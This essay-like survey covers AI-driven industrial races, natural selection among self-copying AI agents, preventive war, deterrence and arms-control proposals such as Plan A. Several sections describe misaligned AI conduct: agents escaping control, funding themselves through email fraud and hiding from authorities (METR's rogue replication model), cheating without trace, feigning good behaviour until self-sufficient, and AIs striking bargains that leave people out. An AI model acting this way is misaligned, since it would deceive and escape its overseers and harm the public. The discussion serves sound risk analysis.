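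### Where a lasting difference could come from

The most obvious advantage a developer could have is better AI, which could design factories that pay for themselves sooner. The developer could stay ahead until rivals copied it. Rivals have usually copied advances quickly so far, but a shortage of chips may hold them back for longer.

Natural resources probably matter more in the later doublings. In the first few, a country with good factories and little sunlight will do better than one with a sunny desert and no factories. Later, the country with more land and minerals can keep growing after its rival has run out of room. Space could matter even more, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that a country with 90 percent of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming 90 percent of the solar system. It is less sure that a country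 with 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent of the solar system.

A country can also grow faster by consuming less. Part 1 of Binder's series compares two countries of equal size that have the same technology and could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces more than twice as much as the one that reinvests half. Looser rules on construction or pollution would also speed up growth. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage of this kind and win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI.

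But a government that sees its rival pulling ahead can choose to raise its investment rate or relax its rules, whereas it cannot choose to have better AI. Differences in saving and regulation are therefore unlikely to make one country dominant, but they are very likely to make both countries build faster than either would like, which is what Gubrud meant by an unstable arms race.

Rivalry might even keep the growth going. One reader of Binder's work asked who would buy everything an economy like this could make, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another reader answered that the owners could spend without limit on an arms race.

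### A race measured in years

In Gubrud's race between replicators, starting an hour late could be disastrous. If robot factories double once a year, an hour's delay leaves the rival less than 0.01 percent ahead, and a month's delay leaves it only 6 percent ahead. A government that suspects a build-up has time to investigate and debate it before responding. Gubrud's fear that nobody would dare to wait therefore doesn't apply to this kind of factory.

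The build-up would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated from outside that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Steelworks, mines and thousands of square kilometres of solar panels would be even easier to find. Outsiders would find it harder to tell what the factories were making or how good their AI was, and a factory that makes delivery drones could switch to military ones.

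So robot factories would add little to the danger of a surprise attack in a crisis, which would still depend on the weapons that existed at the time. But governments would feel pressure to build the factories quickly. By Binder's arithmetic, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as many shells and drones as its rival. That ratio would hold until the rival grew faster or the leader ran out of room to expand. Nuclear weapons would still protect the rival from conquest for some time, but few governments would accept that position if they could avoid it by starting sooner.

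The slower pace may not last. Small machines can work faster than large ones because their parts travel shorter distances, which is one reason nanofactories would be so quick. An engineer commenting on part 3 of Binder's series estimated that a machine shop a fifth of the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. If the doubling time fell to the ten days that Binder thinks possible for power supply, a month's lead would give an eightfold advantage. Governments could prepare for that during the first several doublings, which would probably take several years.

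A declining power would also have those years to consider war. In the example of the two blocs, the larger one would watch its rival catch up for more than three years while it was still stronger.

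## Competition among AI agents that copy themselves

So far the competitors have been companies and states that own self-copying technology. AI agents that copy themselves could also compete with each other for computers, electricity and paid work, and the outcome might suit none of their owners.

### What selection requires

Natural selection requires that things copy themselves, that the copies inherit differences, and that some of those differences lead to more copies. Software can meet all three conditions, just as bacteria can.

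Suppose a data centre always runs a million agents, and one in a thousand belongs to a type that skips a safety check. Skipping it saves time, so this type makes 1 percent more copies per generation than the careful type. After *n* generations,

fast agents / careful agents = (1/999) · 1.01^*n*.

The fast type has only 0.3 percent of the places after 100 generations, which would be easy to miss, but it has half after 694 generations and 99.9 percent after 1,388. The fast agents take over by filling slightly more of the places that come free, without ever attacking the careful ones.

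This takes less than four years if a generation lasts a day, but if a generation lasts a year, the fast type takes almost seven centuries to reach half.

### The pessimistic forecasts

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. Colonists send "seeds" to other stars, where each seed builds an industry and launches more seeds. Hanson assumed that colonists want different things, act independently and cannot enforce claims to stars they have not reached. Eventually, the colonists at the front will be those who move at the fastest pace they can sustain, because anyone who stopped for another purpose has fallen behind. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each star survives to settle another.

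Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes what life might be like for colonists at the front of a race to settle space. They would devote almost no resources to luxuries and would strip each star system without caring what they leave behind, though they may still find their lives worth living. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. Selection would be weaker behind the front, because colonists who stay at a star can defend it with fewer resources than an invader would need, and the race has little influence on what they do with it.

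In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers how competition could change minds themselves. In one scenario, emulated people hire specialist software for one mental ability after another, from arithmetic to decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted. The result could be a rich, active economy with nobody conscious in it. In a milder scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because humour and friendship no longer help them compete.

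Bostrom distinguished two ways to lose such a contest. The less competitive minds might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Secure property rights could prevent the first outcome but not the second. People living on savings among fast-growing AI agents would face the second outcome.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection could begin with ordinary commercial AI. He expected companies to give their agents different goals and limits, and to copy the ones that succeed. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. Companies will also stop checking agents that have gone months without needing correction, and competitors that keep checking will fall behind. Once AI designs its own successors,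 several generations could pass within minutes.

Hendrycks calls the agents that would spread in this way selfish, even if nobody designed them to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on this argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build a smarter successor that they understand less well would be selfish in this sense, even if the engineers had asked for it.

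### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think AI development is more like cattle breeding than like evolution in the wild. Farmers bred cattle for generations without making them more dangerous, because the farmers chose which animals reproduced. Similarly, developers keep the models that customers like and retrain the ones that misbehave. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without people choosing which versions survive.

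In April 2026 a team of biologists and AI researchers warned in the journal PNAS that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The team objected to comparing AI development with farming, because breeders select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little to do with control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs far surpass every grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is poor evidence that an agent with a bank account would be easy to control.

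Boudry also argues that deception does not help a model spread, because developers retrain models that deceive people. But they can retrain a model for deception only if somebody notices it. A company that rewards good results will also reward an agent that gets them by cheating, if the cheating leaves no trace.

Some systems are hard to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that rewrites coding agents, tests the new versions and uses the better ones as parents for the next round. Nobody picks the parents by hand, but Boudry counts this as breeding because people set the tests. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot easily use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend the original warning in *Reply to Boudry* by citing the precautionary principle,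 which holds that uncertainty about a grave threat does not justify delaying affordable protection.

### Ways to escape selection

Computers can check every copy against the original, so software could avoid nearly all random mutation. Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age or die, and that owners might be able to restore an earlier version of a system whose goals had drifted. Bostrom accepted that copying could be almost perfect, but noted that new variants also arise when minds learn, gain abilities or combine parts. Perfect copying also does not help if a ruthless type already exists, since the fast type in the data centre example takes over without any mutation.

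An agent with other values could also plan ahead, competing as hard as everyone else until it is safe from rivals and then turning to what it cares about. Assadi traces this idea to Shulman. The plan requires a later period in which defence is much easier than attack, such as Hanson expects behind his frontier. Until then, the patient agent would have to act like the ruthless one. In the data centre, it would skip the safety check too, exposing people to the same danger.

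Bostrom suggested taxing ruthless types of agent and subsidising the others. A data centre's owner could enforce the check more directly, by deleting any agent that skipped it. But if a competing data centre has no such rule and grows 1 percent faster as a result, it will eventually outgrow the first, just as faster-growing agents outgrow slower ones. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution permanently.

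Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. In his view, a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defence could prevent another change of this kind.

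Cooperation sometimes works without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving to the next one each day. They could watch each other, which would be harder for AI agents copying themselves across thousands of computers.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these safeguards fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that no world government forms, a 60 percent chance that cooperation then fails, and a 50 percent chance that, if both fail, defence has no lasting advantage. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. These figures are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. He argues that nobody can dismiss the danger without being very confident in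 at least one safeguard.

### Whether a singleton would be better

Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent. In *Singletons Rule OK*, published on 30 November 2008, he argued that if many agents can attack each other, they will spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they will also race to grab everything unclaimed, and most of them will become Hanson's frontier replicators. He also argued that nobody could stop a cruel owner from tormenting conscious programs on a private computer. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, his fallback was for emulated people to set up a shared operating system with a constitution, perhaps under majority control.

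Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, pointed out that many wasteful government projects began with the claim that a region must win some race. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply the next day, he agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he feared the total war that might be needed to create one. To him, a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of war on everybody else. Yudkowsky did not see how writing a program could be an act of war, and he had in mind singletons that would leave people free to run their own lives.

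Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about how to reach their goal than about the goal itself. Hanson said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted its assumptions. But rivals have to judge a project before they can see what its AI will do, so a benevolent project could still provoke the war Hanson feared.

Readers of the post also disagreed. One preferred a world of warring powers to any singleton, because a tyrant would eventually seize control of the singleton and freedom would never return. Another pointed out that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall replicators once they have spread. That is an advantage only if whoever controls the singleton is willing to give up power.

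Another reader doubted that selection would have time to produce Hanson's replicators, since about 80 doublings would give one colony for every star within sight. Over 80 generations, a 1 percent advantage multiplies a type's relative numbers by only 2.2. However, colonists have to travel in stages, and crossing the galaxy in hops of 100 light years would take about 1,000 generations, enough for the same advantage to multiply the type's relative numbers by about 21,000.

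### Bargains that leave people out

AI agents might avoid war with each other by making a deal. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that they could enforce agreements by examining each other's source code. Assadi quotes Yudkowsky's later, stronger claim that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent even if people try to play them off against each other.

Such a deal need not include people. In a comment on *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with hostile goals that would gain 10 units of value by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over. Two equally strong AIs like this could peacefully divide everything and get 500 each. Neither would gain by speeding up or striking first, so their competition would be stable, but people would have lost everything. European powers made a similar deal at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, when they agreed on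 rules for claiming African territory without any African government taking part.

It is uncertain whether AIs could trust each other enough to cooperate. Assadi notes that today's systems are neural networks, which may understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains. Even readable code can be deceptive. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest were asked to write software that two countries could use to confirm that objects presented for dismantling were real nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless, but it would accept an object with very little nuclear material.

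This difficulty may only delay a bargain, since AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. In the meantime, the difficulty makes conflict between them more likely. People would do best to bargain early, while they still have something the AIs need. Bostrom made the related suggestion that in a war between many advanced minds, some of the less competitive ones might join the winning side in return for permanent protection.

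### Dependence as a restraint

Even an AI that cares nothing for people has a reason not to destroy them if it relies on them for electricity and chips. Without people to do repairs and make new chips, its power would fail and its computers would gradually wear out. It would no longer have this reason if it became fully self-sufficient.

The restraint would weaken long before then. If automation left AI dependent on only a few thousand technicians, as Cotra thinks plausible, an AI would have a reason to protect them and the people who fed them, but not the other eight billion people. If Lee's doubts about automation prove right, though, an AI will still need a great many people in many places.

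Even an AI that needs people might not treat them well. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved workers and forced them to work. An AI that controlled a country's water supply or payment system might force engineers to keep running the power stations it needs. Workers could use the AI's dependence on them as leverage only if they could stop work together before it could punish or replace them.

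An AI that expected to be self-sufficient in five years would have a reason to cooperate until then even if its intentions were bad, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that they were good. People could try to keep AIs dependent on them by reserving some essential jobs for themselves. But an owner who automated those jobs would grow faster than one who did not, so competition would tend to end that dependence.

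### AI populations that nobody controls

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, examines a scenario in which AI agents escape their developer's control, or somebody steals the model, and the agents earn money, acquire chips and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. It estimated that the agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from 5 percent of the market for scams that impersonate colleagues or suppliers by email. They might then buy chips through shell companies and spread them over many hidden sites.

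That scenario concerned future agents, and models have since become much better at several of the steps in the replication tests of 2025 and 2026. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it. He accepts the PNAS team's warning that incomplete attempts to wipe it out would favour the versions best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, as with computer viruses, in which obedient AI systems help hunt the feral ones.

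The comparison with computer viruses is imperfect because a virus cannot devise new strategies but can run on almost any computer, whereas a capable AI model needs expensive chips. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, $300 million a year would buy 7,500 chips annually, while the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands.

Feral agents would also have to compete with legal ones. Suppose a legal agent earns $1.10 for every dollar it costs to run. If hiding adds 15 percent to the costs, a feral agent would spend $1.15 to earn the same $1.10. It would have to support itself by theft or fraud, which would give banks and the police a reason to pursue it. It would also fall behind as developers trained better models, unless it could steal or download one. An agent that replaced itself with somebody else's model would no longer be copying itself, so selection would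 have less effect.

TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that the PNAS team fears efficient replicators would eventually divert energy and other resources that people need to survive. A population of replicators running on 7,500 chips would use roughly 10 megawatts, about as much as several thousand American homes. It could do a lot of damage through crime and sabotage, but it would not threaten humanity's energy supply unless it could build its own power stations and chip factories, or seize existing ones and keep them running.

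## First strikes, expectations and agreements

A government that suspects its rival of racing may start racing before it knows whether it is right. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of the danger comes from such suspicions and how much from the technology itself.

### Whether belief in a race can create one

Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* observes that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war against an enemy who will accept nothing less than complete victory. People who believe they are in a total war stop sharing and trading, and put everything into growth or weapons. Their opponents then have to do the same, which makes the belief true. There may be no shooting for a long time, since the best strategy may be to grow first and turn the gains into military power at the end.

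Hanson thought it would be much safer if the firms that developed brain emulations expected one another to seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on other firms, and therefore did the same. He also thought governments exaggerate both the benefits of being first and the harm of letting somebody else lead.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might itself provoke violence. He preferred "winner-take-all", meaning that a technology tends to give one competitor the option of dominating everyone else, whether or not that competitor takes the option. He thought these technologies had this property whatever people believed about them, and that escaping it would take a special effort, such as binding agreements made in advance. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots the losers or starves them.

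A small invented example shows when each of them is right. Two countries can either trade or race, and the first country's payoffs are:

| | Rival trades | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country trades | 10 | 0 |
| First country races | 8 | 4 |

If the first country thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, trading is worth 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Trading is better as long as *p* is below one third. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do, as Hanson feared, and reassurance could prevent a race.

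Now suppose that a country that races alone gets 20 instead of 8. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each get 4, when they could each have had 10 by not racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses to introduce the rivalry between the United States and China. Trust alone cannot prevent this race, because each country would gain by racing even if it were sure that the other would not. Fast self-replication makes this case more likely, since it raises the value of a short head start.

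A shared danger can instead encourage cooperation. If racing alone for the prize of 20 carried a 55 percent chance of losing everything, its expected value would be only 9, and two countries that trusted each other would go back to trading. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise found that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the AGI race could create conditions for cooperation.

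Few technology races in history have had one country as the outright winner. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country now has all three, and the balance of power hardly changed. His main exception is the atomic bomb, which a country either has or lacks, whereas a country two years behind in most technologies just has a slightly worse version. Alexander thinks AI is like most technologies, unless it improves itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. He adds that anyone who expects such fast self-improvement should worry about losing control of the AI.

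None of Alexander's three technologies could copy itself. Power stations do not build more power stations, for example, so electrifying first did not let a country electrify ever faster. His examples are good evidence about AI as a product that companies sell, but weaker evidence about AI that runs its own industry.

Talk of a race has already affected policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have cited China when arguing for military contracts and against regulation. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the "AI war". According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), officials in Beijing talk less about AGI and more about industrial uses of AI. This is only partly reassuring, because those uses include robots and manufacturing,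 which a self-replicating industry would need.

### Attacking while there is still time

Two governments can go to war even if neither misunderstands the other. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explained preventive attack as a commitment problem. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if that would prevent a war now. But its rival knows that nothing will hold the rising state to that promise once it is stronger.

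Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

If the declining state waits, the rising state could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war next year and will not settle for less. The declining state would then get at most 20. Each side can expect 40 from a war now, so the declining state does better to attack. Yet both would do better with an even split, which would give each 50.

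More generally, if the declining state's chance of winning is *p* now and *q* next year, it does better by attacking now when 100*p* − 10 is more than 100*q* + 10. Its chance must therefore be about to fall by more than 20 percentage points, which is the two sides' combined losses from fighting as a share of the prize.

The rising state could prevent the war by handing over 20 in advance. But territory and factories take time to transfer, so perhaps it can hand over only 10 a year. If the whole shift in power happens within a year, the rising state cannot hand over enough and the declining state attacks. If the declining state's chances fall by 8 points a year for five years, transfers of 8, 8 and 4 in the first three years will keep the peace. After that, the declining state has nothing to gain from a war. There would be time for concessions like these if factories doubled once a year, but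 probably not if they doubled every week.

Nuclear weapons can reverse the result. Suppose an attack carries a 30 percent chance of retaliation that would do 200 worth of damage to the attacker. This lowers the expected value of attacking by 60, from 40 to −20, so the declining state would do better to give up the whole prize than to attack. It is unlikely to have to give up the prize if it has nuclear weapons of its own, because the rising state would face the same expected loss of 60 next year. The rising state could then expect only 20 from a war, so the declining state could demand as much as 80.

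This protection lasts only while both sides believe that the weapons would survive an attack. Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal in a single attack, because nobody can rehearse one under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from computer networks. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

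Gubrud expected replicating machines to overcome some of these defences by numbers alone. But having more machines does not help a government know whether its plan will work the first time, so Fearon's point about rehearsal applies even to an attacker with a much larger force.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons has the same reason to attack as one that is right. A few years of rapid factory growth might create that fear, even if the factories had produced no weapon that could disarm a rival.

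Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways such pressures could lead to war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The arithmetic above can also apply to a leader. If its chance of winning a war is 90 percent now and will fall to 50 percent when others catch up, it can expect 80 from fighting now and at most 60 from waiting. This incentive does not always lead to war, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

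### Racing and safety

Competitors can also cause a disaster without attacking anyone, if they skip safety work to save time. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in a 2016 paper, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extended the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023).

In the simplest version, two states each have a fixed capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the state with the higher performance wins. The winner then uses the technology, and the probability of a disaster that harms both states is one minus the winner's safety. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins without a disaster. If the states know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

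safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. The leader gives up as much safety as it must to stay in front, so a close race is much more dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues found that when enmity is high, states that know each other's capabilities run a greater risk than states that know only their own.

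Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ is its own performance, *k*₂ is its rival's, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 99 percent if *m* is 50. At low decisiveness, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so both states are more careful. Knowing each other's capabilities then makes the race safer, because states that turn out to be far apart compete less. At high decisiveness, openness makes the race more dangerous, because states that turn out to be close cut corners to win. In one set of simulations, the change came at a decisiveness of about 6.

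Secrecy made the missile race of the late 1950s worse. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev's boasts seemed to confirm it. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Americans went on building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

Self-replication makes a race more decisive. Suppose two stocks of machines double at the same rate, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the size of its stock. The chance of winning then follows the formula above, with performance measured as time ahead and

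*m* = ln 2 / doubling time.

A four-week lead gives a 51 percent chance of winning if stocks double once a year, and 94 percent if they double every week. Faster replication therefore moves a race towards the conditions in which openness between close rivals is dangerous. But in these models each state chooses its level of safety only once, and cannot inspect its rival, respond to what it finds or attack.

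In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give states more choice over when to use the technology. In each period, a state can use it immediately or wait to understand it better. When enmity is high, a capable laggard becomes the main danger, because using the technology before understanding it may be its only way to win. The risk of disaster then falls if the laggard catches up. They compare such a laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cutting across the track. A laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile, does not take this gamble.

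Both results can be true of the same rivalry at different times, because the competitors have different choices in each model. Rapid self-replication would probably make the trailing developer more tempted to cut back on testing, since each week of testing would put it much further behind.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast the race to AGI should be. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies are already cutting corners to keep up. Brundage has the stronger argument if AI systems can replicate quickly, because shortening the period of uncertainty helps little if a rival can still build an overwhelming force within it.

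### Sharing technology to prevent a race

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a similar bargain could prevent a race for "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives a large and lasting advantage to whoever makes it first. In their model, the leader shares some of its less advanced discoveries as long as the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing.

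Paying the laggard to stay out would be simpler than sharing knowledge with it, but it often fails. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs the laggard's restraint and will stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race again is credible.

Whether the bargain works depends on how far behind the laggard is. If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up even without a bargain. If they are worth more and the breakthrough is very valuable, the laggard will always prefer racing to getting nothing, and the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or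 more behind, the leader would rather not share. Higher stakes can make a bargain easier, because a leader with more to lose will make a deal with a rival that is further behind.

The model has only two states. Discoveries come at random, at most one per state in each period, and accidents hurt both states. The basic version assumes that each state can see what the other does, although Stafford and Trager found that a bargain could hold despite some cheating.

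Self-replication would strain this bargain. If AI research produced ten discoveries in the time it took officials to approve one transfer, the gap between leader and laggard would not stay at the right size for long. The leader would also find it harder to choose what to share. Unlike a civilian reactor, a self-copying factory could soon become thousands, and the country that received it could switch them to making weapons. The leader could share medicines or finished goods more safely, but these would do less to keep the laggard close.

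The laggard also has to accept that the leader will reach the breakthrough first. It might accept this for a profitable technology, but would be unlikely to if it expected the breakthrough to leave it defenceless. Attacking the leader would then become tempting, and the model does not include that option.

### Threats to disable a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to hold competitors back. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes this proposal, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under it, any state that tried to gain sole dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre.

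IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument in three steps. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China therefore acts to prevent this. Third, the United States backs down to avoid risking a world war. If all three steps hold, neither country can develop superintelligence alone. Supporters of the proposal conclude that it is safest for both to advance slowly together while the threat remains.

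Critics doubt that states should rely on such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, and want the United States, whether or not it wins the race, to prepare for whatever rivals do with advanced AI. In the 2025 collection, Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects: protecting them, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals something better than attacking. Retaliation works poorly against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

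Deciding when to act is also harder than in nuclear deterrence. A government can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. It must judge how close the rival is, and both sides may get this wrong. For example, a training run meant to improve customer service could look much like a bid for dominance from outside.

The threat of sabotage would be most effective against AI as it is now, which depends on large data centres and chips from a few suppliers. It weakens as industry becomes able to rebuild itself. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of a self-replicating industry would set it back by 6.6 doublings. That is more than six years if the industry doubles once a year, but only about 46 days if it doubles every week. A government that relied on the threat would therefore have good reason to strike before its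 rival's factories became self-sufficient, even though the threat was meant to make an attack unnecessary.

### Inspection and a shared security system

As a remedy, Gubrud proposed in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that governments let their treaty partners monitor them. He accepted that nobody could verify a ban on every use of assemblers in weapons. But he argued that a dangerous build-up would involve huge quantities of weapons, and that a promise not to make such quantities, or prepare factories to do so, would be much easier to verify.

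He also wanted a worldwide ban on placing or testing weapons in orbit and on aiming weapons from the ground at objects in space. He thought governments should settle who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone can exploit them. Although he thought nuclear weapons might keep a confrontation stable for a while, he wanted countries to continue disarming.

Gubrud expected a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis, because even a threat of force could make a country withdraw. Inspections would be much easier to set up before a race than during one. But arms control gets most of its support from public fear of war, which is lowest when relations are good and agreement is easiest.

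Inspection can stop a cheater from doubling its stock only if other governments notice the cheating and respond within one doubling time. If the number of factories doubles every year, inspectors can visit a suspicious site and report to their governments with months left for diplomacy. If it doubles every ten days, governments would need permanent sensors and would have to agree on their response in advance. If replicators double every fifteen minutes, governments could not meet in time, and the inspectors would have to be able to shut down the factories themselves.

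An arrangement like that would be close to the "integrated international security system" that Gubrud thought countries would eventually need. Countries would keep their own local laws but no longer confront each other with separate armies. The system could remain stable even if replication were very fast, because no country would have a rival force to outbuild. But it requires the most trust of these remedies, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

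Inspectors would also have to tell civilian production from military production. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is especially hard for AI, because the two uses are often identical and close inspection would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. That might work for robots but not for the factories that make them, because a factory can change what it makes. Limits on the number of factories and robots would be easier to check.

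### Plan A and its cap on growth

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes an agreement between the United States and China called "Plan A". In the scenario, the two countries delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. They also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

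*Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, quotes the plan's rules for robots. The participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor those zones much as they monitor data centres, and let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and each robot permit costs about $200,000.

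Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, which is still extremely fast. But at that rate, a month's head start would bring only a small advantage, and other governments could respond before it mattered much. The cap works by lengthening the doubling time, which most of the other remedies don't change. Public research also helps, because it removes most of the lead that one developer could gain from secret discoveries.

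The price of a permit also gives some idea of how tempting it would be to cheat. A company that built 10,000 robots without permits would save $2 billion. More importantly, a country that left the agreement would be free of the cap, and its factories would multiply as fast as technology then allowed. That technology would probably have improved while the agreement was in force.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors foresaw a similar problem with computing power. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he explains that if the deal collapsed after several years, the competitors might race with 10 or even 100 times as many chips as before. The plan therefore makes new computing power easy to disable or destroy. Each side could hold a switch to disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese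 could build theirs in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

Destroying the chips would not be enough if robots and factories could quickly make more. The review mentions measures for bombing the robots or making them destroy themselves, but questions how reliable these measures would be. Kokotajlo's case for verification also depends on today's supply chains. He says that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. A hidden factory that made its own advanced chips would undermine his case, though nobody is close to building one small enough to hide.

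The politics may be harder than the engineering. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while a limit based on existing numbers would preserve it, and the two sides would also argue about what counts as a robot. The people who proposed the plan put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

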